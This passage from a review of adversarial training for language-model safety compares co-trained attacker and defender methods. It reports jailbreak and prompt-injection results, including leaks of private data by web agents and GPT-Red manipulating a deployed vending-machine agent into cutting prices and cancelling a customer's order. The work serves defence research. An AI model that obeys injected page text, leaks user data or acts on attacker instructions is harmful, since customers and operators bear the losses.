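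The comparison may be unfair to Self-RedTeam on Llama, because Paulus and colleagues trained that model themselves with the published code. It answered 73% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests in their tests, while Liu and colleagues reported 94% for their own version. The two groups also used different judges.

#### How much the learning attacker contributed

Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time, using Qwen. The table gives the share of harmful replies.

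| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging of weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

Stopping the attacker from improving made the defender less safe, but changing the judge or removing the averaging did far more damage. Much of AdvGame's advantage therefore comes from a better training procedure. None of these variants made the attacker's reward zero-sum again while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show how much the new game itself helps.

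One theoretical reason a learning attacker may matter less here than in robotics is that the defender reads each prompt before replying. The drone in the first section, by contrast, had to choose its speed before it encountered the weather. Paulus and colleagues point out that if the defender could store a separate policy for every prompt, its best policy would not depend on the attacker. The best reply to one prompt would stay the same however often the attacker sent others, assuming the prompt reveals whether the request is harmful. A real defender has one network for all prompts and limited training time, so the attacker mainly helps by choosing which prompts the defender trains on.

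That practice covered only readable text. AdvGame reduced Qwen's failure rate from 45% to 7% against PAIR, an attack method that repeatedly rewrites readable prompts. The trained model still failed 25% of the time against GCG, which uses the target's weights to find strings of characters that often look like nonsense. This rate was slightly higher than with Self-RedTeam.

### Agents that read hostile web pages

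Unlike those two studies, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares co-training with a one-sided method that keeps searching for new attacks. It does this for agents that browse the web. In its method, ARLAS, the attacker adds text to each page the agent visits, and the agent has to complete a task without revealing private information about an invented user.

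If private information leaks, the attacker gets +1 and the agent gets −1. If the agent completes its task, the agent gets +1 and the attacker gets −1. If the agent fails or runs out of time, both get −1. The rewards in this last case don't sum to zero, although Wang and colleagues call the game zero-sum. The shared penalty is useful because an attacker gains nothing by merely making the task impossible, and an agent can't win by doing nothing.

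The agent trains against every earlier version of the attacker so that it doesn't forget old defences, while the attacker trains only against the latest agent. The comparison method is automated red teaming (ART), in which fixed models write attacks and revise the ones that fail, and only the agent learns. The table shows results for Google's Gemma 3 12B. AgentDojo is a separate safety test with unfamiliar tasks and attacks.

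| Agent's training | Leaks, average over all attackers | Leaks, ARLAS attacker | Tasks completed without attack | Successful attacks, AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 55% | 38% | 6.3% |
| Tasks only | 19% | 48% | 59% | 8.0% |
| ART | 15% | 39% | 57% | 6.5% |
| ARLAS, latest attacker only | 15% | 41% | 55% | 6.6% |
| ARLAS | 12% | 34% | 56% | 5.4% |

ARLAS beat one-sided red teaming by five percentage points against the strongest attacker and did about as well on ordinary tasks. This advantage disappeared when the agent trained only against the latest attacker, so keeping old attackers seems to have mattered at least as much as letting the attacker learn.

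The remaining risk is high, since the attacker obtained private information in a third of episodes. When Wang and colleagues paired agents and attackers from the same stage of training, leaks became more common at later stages, so the attacker was improving faster than the agent. On AgentDojo, an older adversarial training method did as well as ARLAS. Qwen3 14B was already hard to attack on that test, and ARLAS reduced the rate of successful attacks only from 1.6% to 1.4%.

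### Does co-training keep attacks varied?

A defender learns little from practising against an attacker that keeps repeating one tactic. Liu and colleagues report that co-training prevents this repetition. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the co-trained attacker's. Wang and colleagues also found that the variety of attacks increased throughout training.

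Other work in 2026 found the opposite. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) reports that co-training with GRPO tends to collapse the variety of attacks. In November, Tava (2026) reproduced the effect in three runs in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. Tava measured how much an attacker's prompts for the same harmful request varied in meaning. After 24 updates, the trained attackers kept only 61% to 63% of the untrained attacker's variety. Meanwhile, the share of requests on which their first attempt worked rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 81%.

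Tava's second study that month compared training the attacker and defender together with training the attacker against a fixed defender. Variety is again relative to the untrained attacker, and the success rates are against the original defender.

| | Variety after 12 updates | Variety after 24 updates | Successful attacks after 12 | Successful attacks after 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained defender | 89% | 55% | 50% | 84% |
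| Fixed defender | 50% | 52% | 61% | 67% |
| Co-trained, attacker learns at half the rate | 100% | 71% | 16% | 53% |

The disagreement is partly about the comparison. Liu and colleagues mainly compare co-training with training against a fixed defender, and Tava's results agree with theirs at 12 updates, when co-training appeared to preserve variety. By 24 updates the difference between the two methods had almost vanished, so in Tava's setup co-training delayed the loss of variety but didn't prevent it.

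The studies also measure different things. Wang and colleagues measure variety across the pooled attacks from every version of the attacker so far. Suppose each of ten versions uses only one attack, and any two of these attacks are 0.9 apart. Each version has zero variety, but the pooled measure climbs from 0 to 0.81 as versions are added. Pooling is reasonable for ARLAS, whose agent trains against all the old attackers, but it can hide how little variety each version has.

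Liu and colleagues compared attackers from the same late stage of training, so pooling doesn't explain their result. Their co-trained attacker was about 4% more varied than the untrained model. Rewarding it for preserving each request's meaning might have helped keep its attacks varied, whereas Tava's attacker earned reward only for success. But Liu's attacker became repetitive when trained against a fixed defender, despite starting from varied requests.

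How quickly the defender learned may be a better explanation. Liu's defender learned at every training step, and attacks on it became less successful over time. Tava's had only about 12 small optimisation steps after every second attacker update. Near the end of training, 57% to 65% of attacks still beat the current co-trained defender, compared with 51% to 67% for the fixed one. The attacker could keep using its most common attack because it still worked. If this explanation is right, co-training preserves variety only when the defender learns fast enough to make old attacks fail.

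Nobody has tested this directly. Tava notes that more extensive defender training could give different results, and suggests changing the attacker's reward to prevent the narrowing. Each row of the table comes from one run. The first two runs had identical settings until the first defender update, but by then their variety already differed by 16 percentage points.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has since built an attacker for both training and testing. *GPT‑Red*, published on July 15, 2026, describes this red-teaming model, which OpenAI trained with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs. Post-training is the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text.

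GPT-Red trained by reinforcement learning alongside a varied group of defender models. In each training scenario, it controlled one piece of text, such as part of a file, an email or a banner on a web page. It earned reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks.

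This is co-training, but unlike Pinto and colleagues, the engineers mainly wanted the adversary. Once GPT-Red was finished, OpenAI used it to write prompt injections to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. Keeping GPT-Red separate from OpenAI's public models also keeps its learned skills from users who might misuse them.

#### As a tester

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red teamers on a copy of a published prompt-injection challenge. Both attacked GPT-5.1, an older model, in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the humans in 13%.

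The percentages count scenarios in which at least one attack worked, so they depend on how many attempts each side made as well as on skill. GPT-Red also may not have found everything the humans did, since an attacker can succeed in 84% of scenarios and still miss the 13% in which people succeeded. OpenAI therefore has good reason to continue human and outside testing, as it plans to.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulated copy, then used its attacks on the real agent. It made the agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. This is stronger evidence of a practical weakness than a simulated failure, because the attacks worked on a deployed system about which GPT-Red had only partial information.

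#### As a source of training attacks

OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training each production model since GPT-5.3. One of those earlier versions found a type of attack that imitates the target's own reasoning. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI tested. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed one-sixth as often on OpenAI's hardest test of direct prompt injection as the company's best production model from four months earlier.

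OpenAI says these gains did not come from refusing more requests. It tested specifically for over-refusal and found no loss of general ability. However, GPT-5.6 came from a whole new training process, so comparing it with older models doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red's attacks.

In scenarios kept out of training, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. But if each attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker who tried 2,000 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

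GPT-5.6 had also trained on attacks from the same GPT-Red that produced this figure, so, like KataGo's repaired networks, it may still be vulnerable to new attackers. A harder test would freeze GPT-5.6 and train GPT-Red further against it, rewarding GPT-Red for finding attacks unlike its earlier ones.
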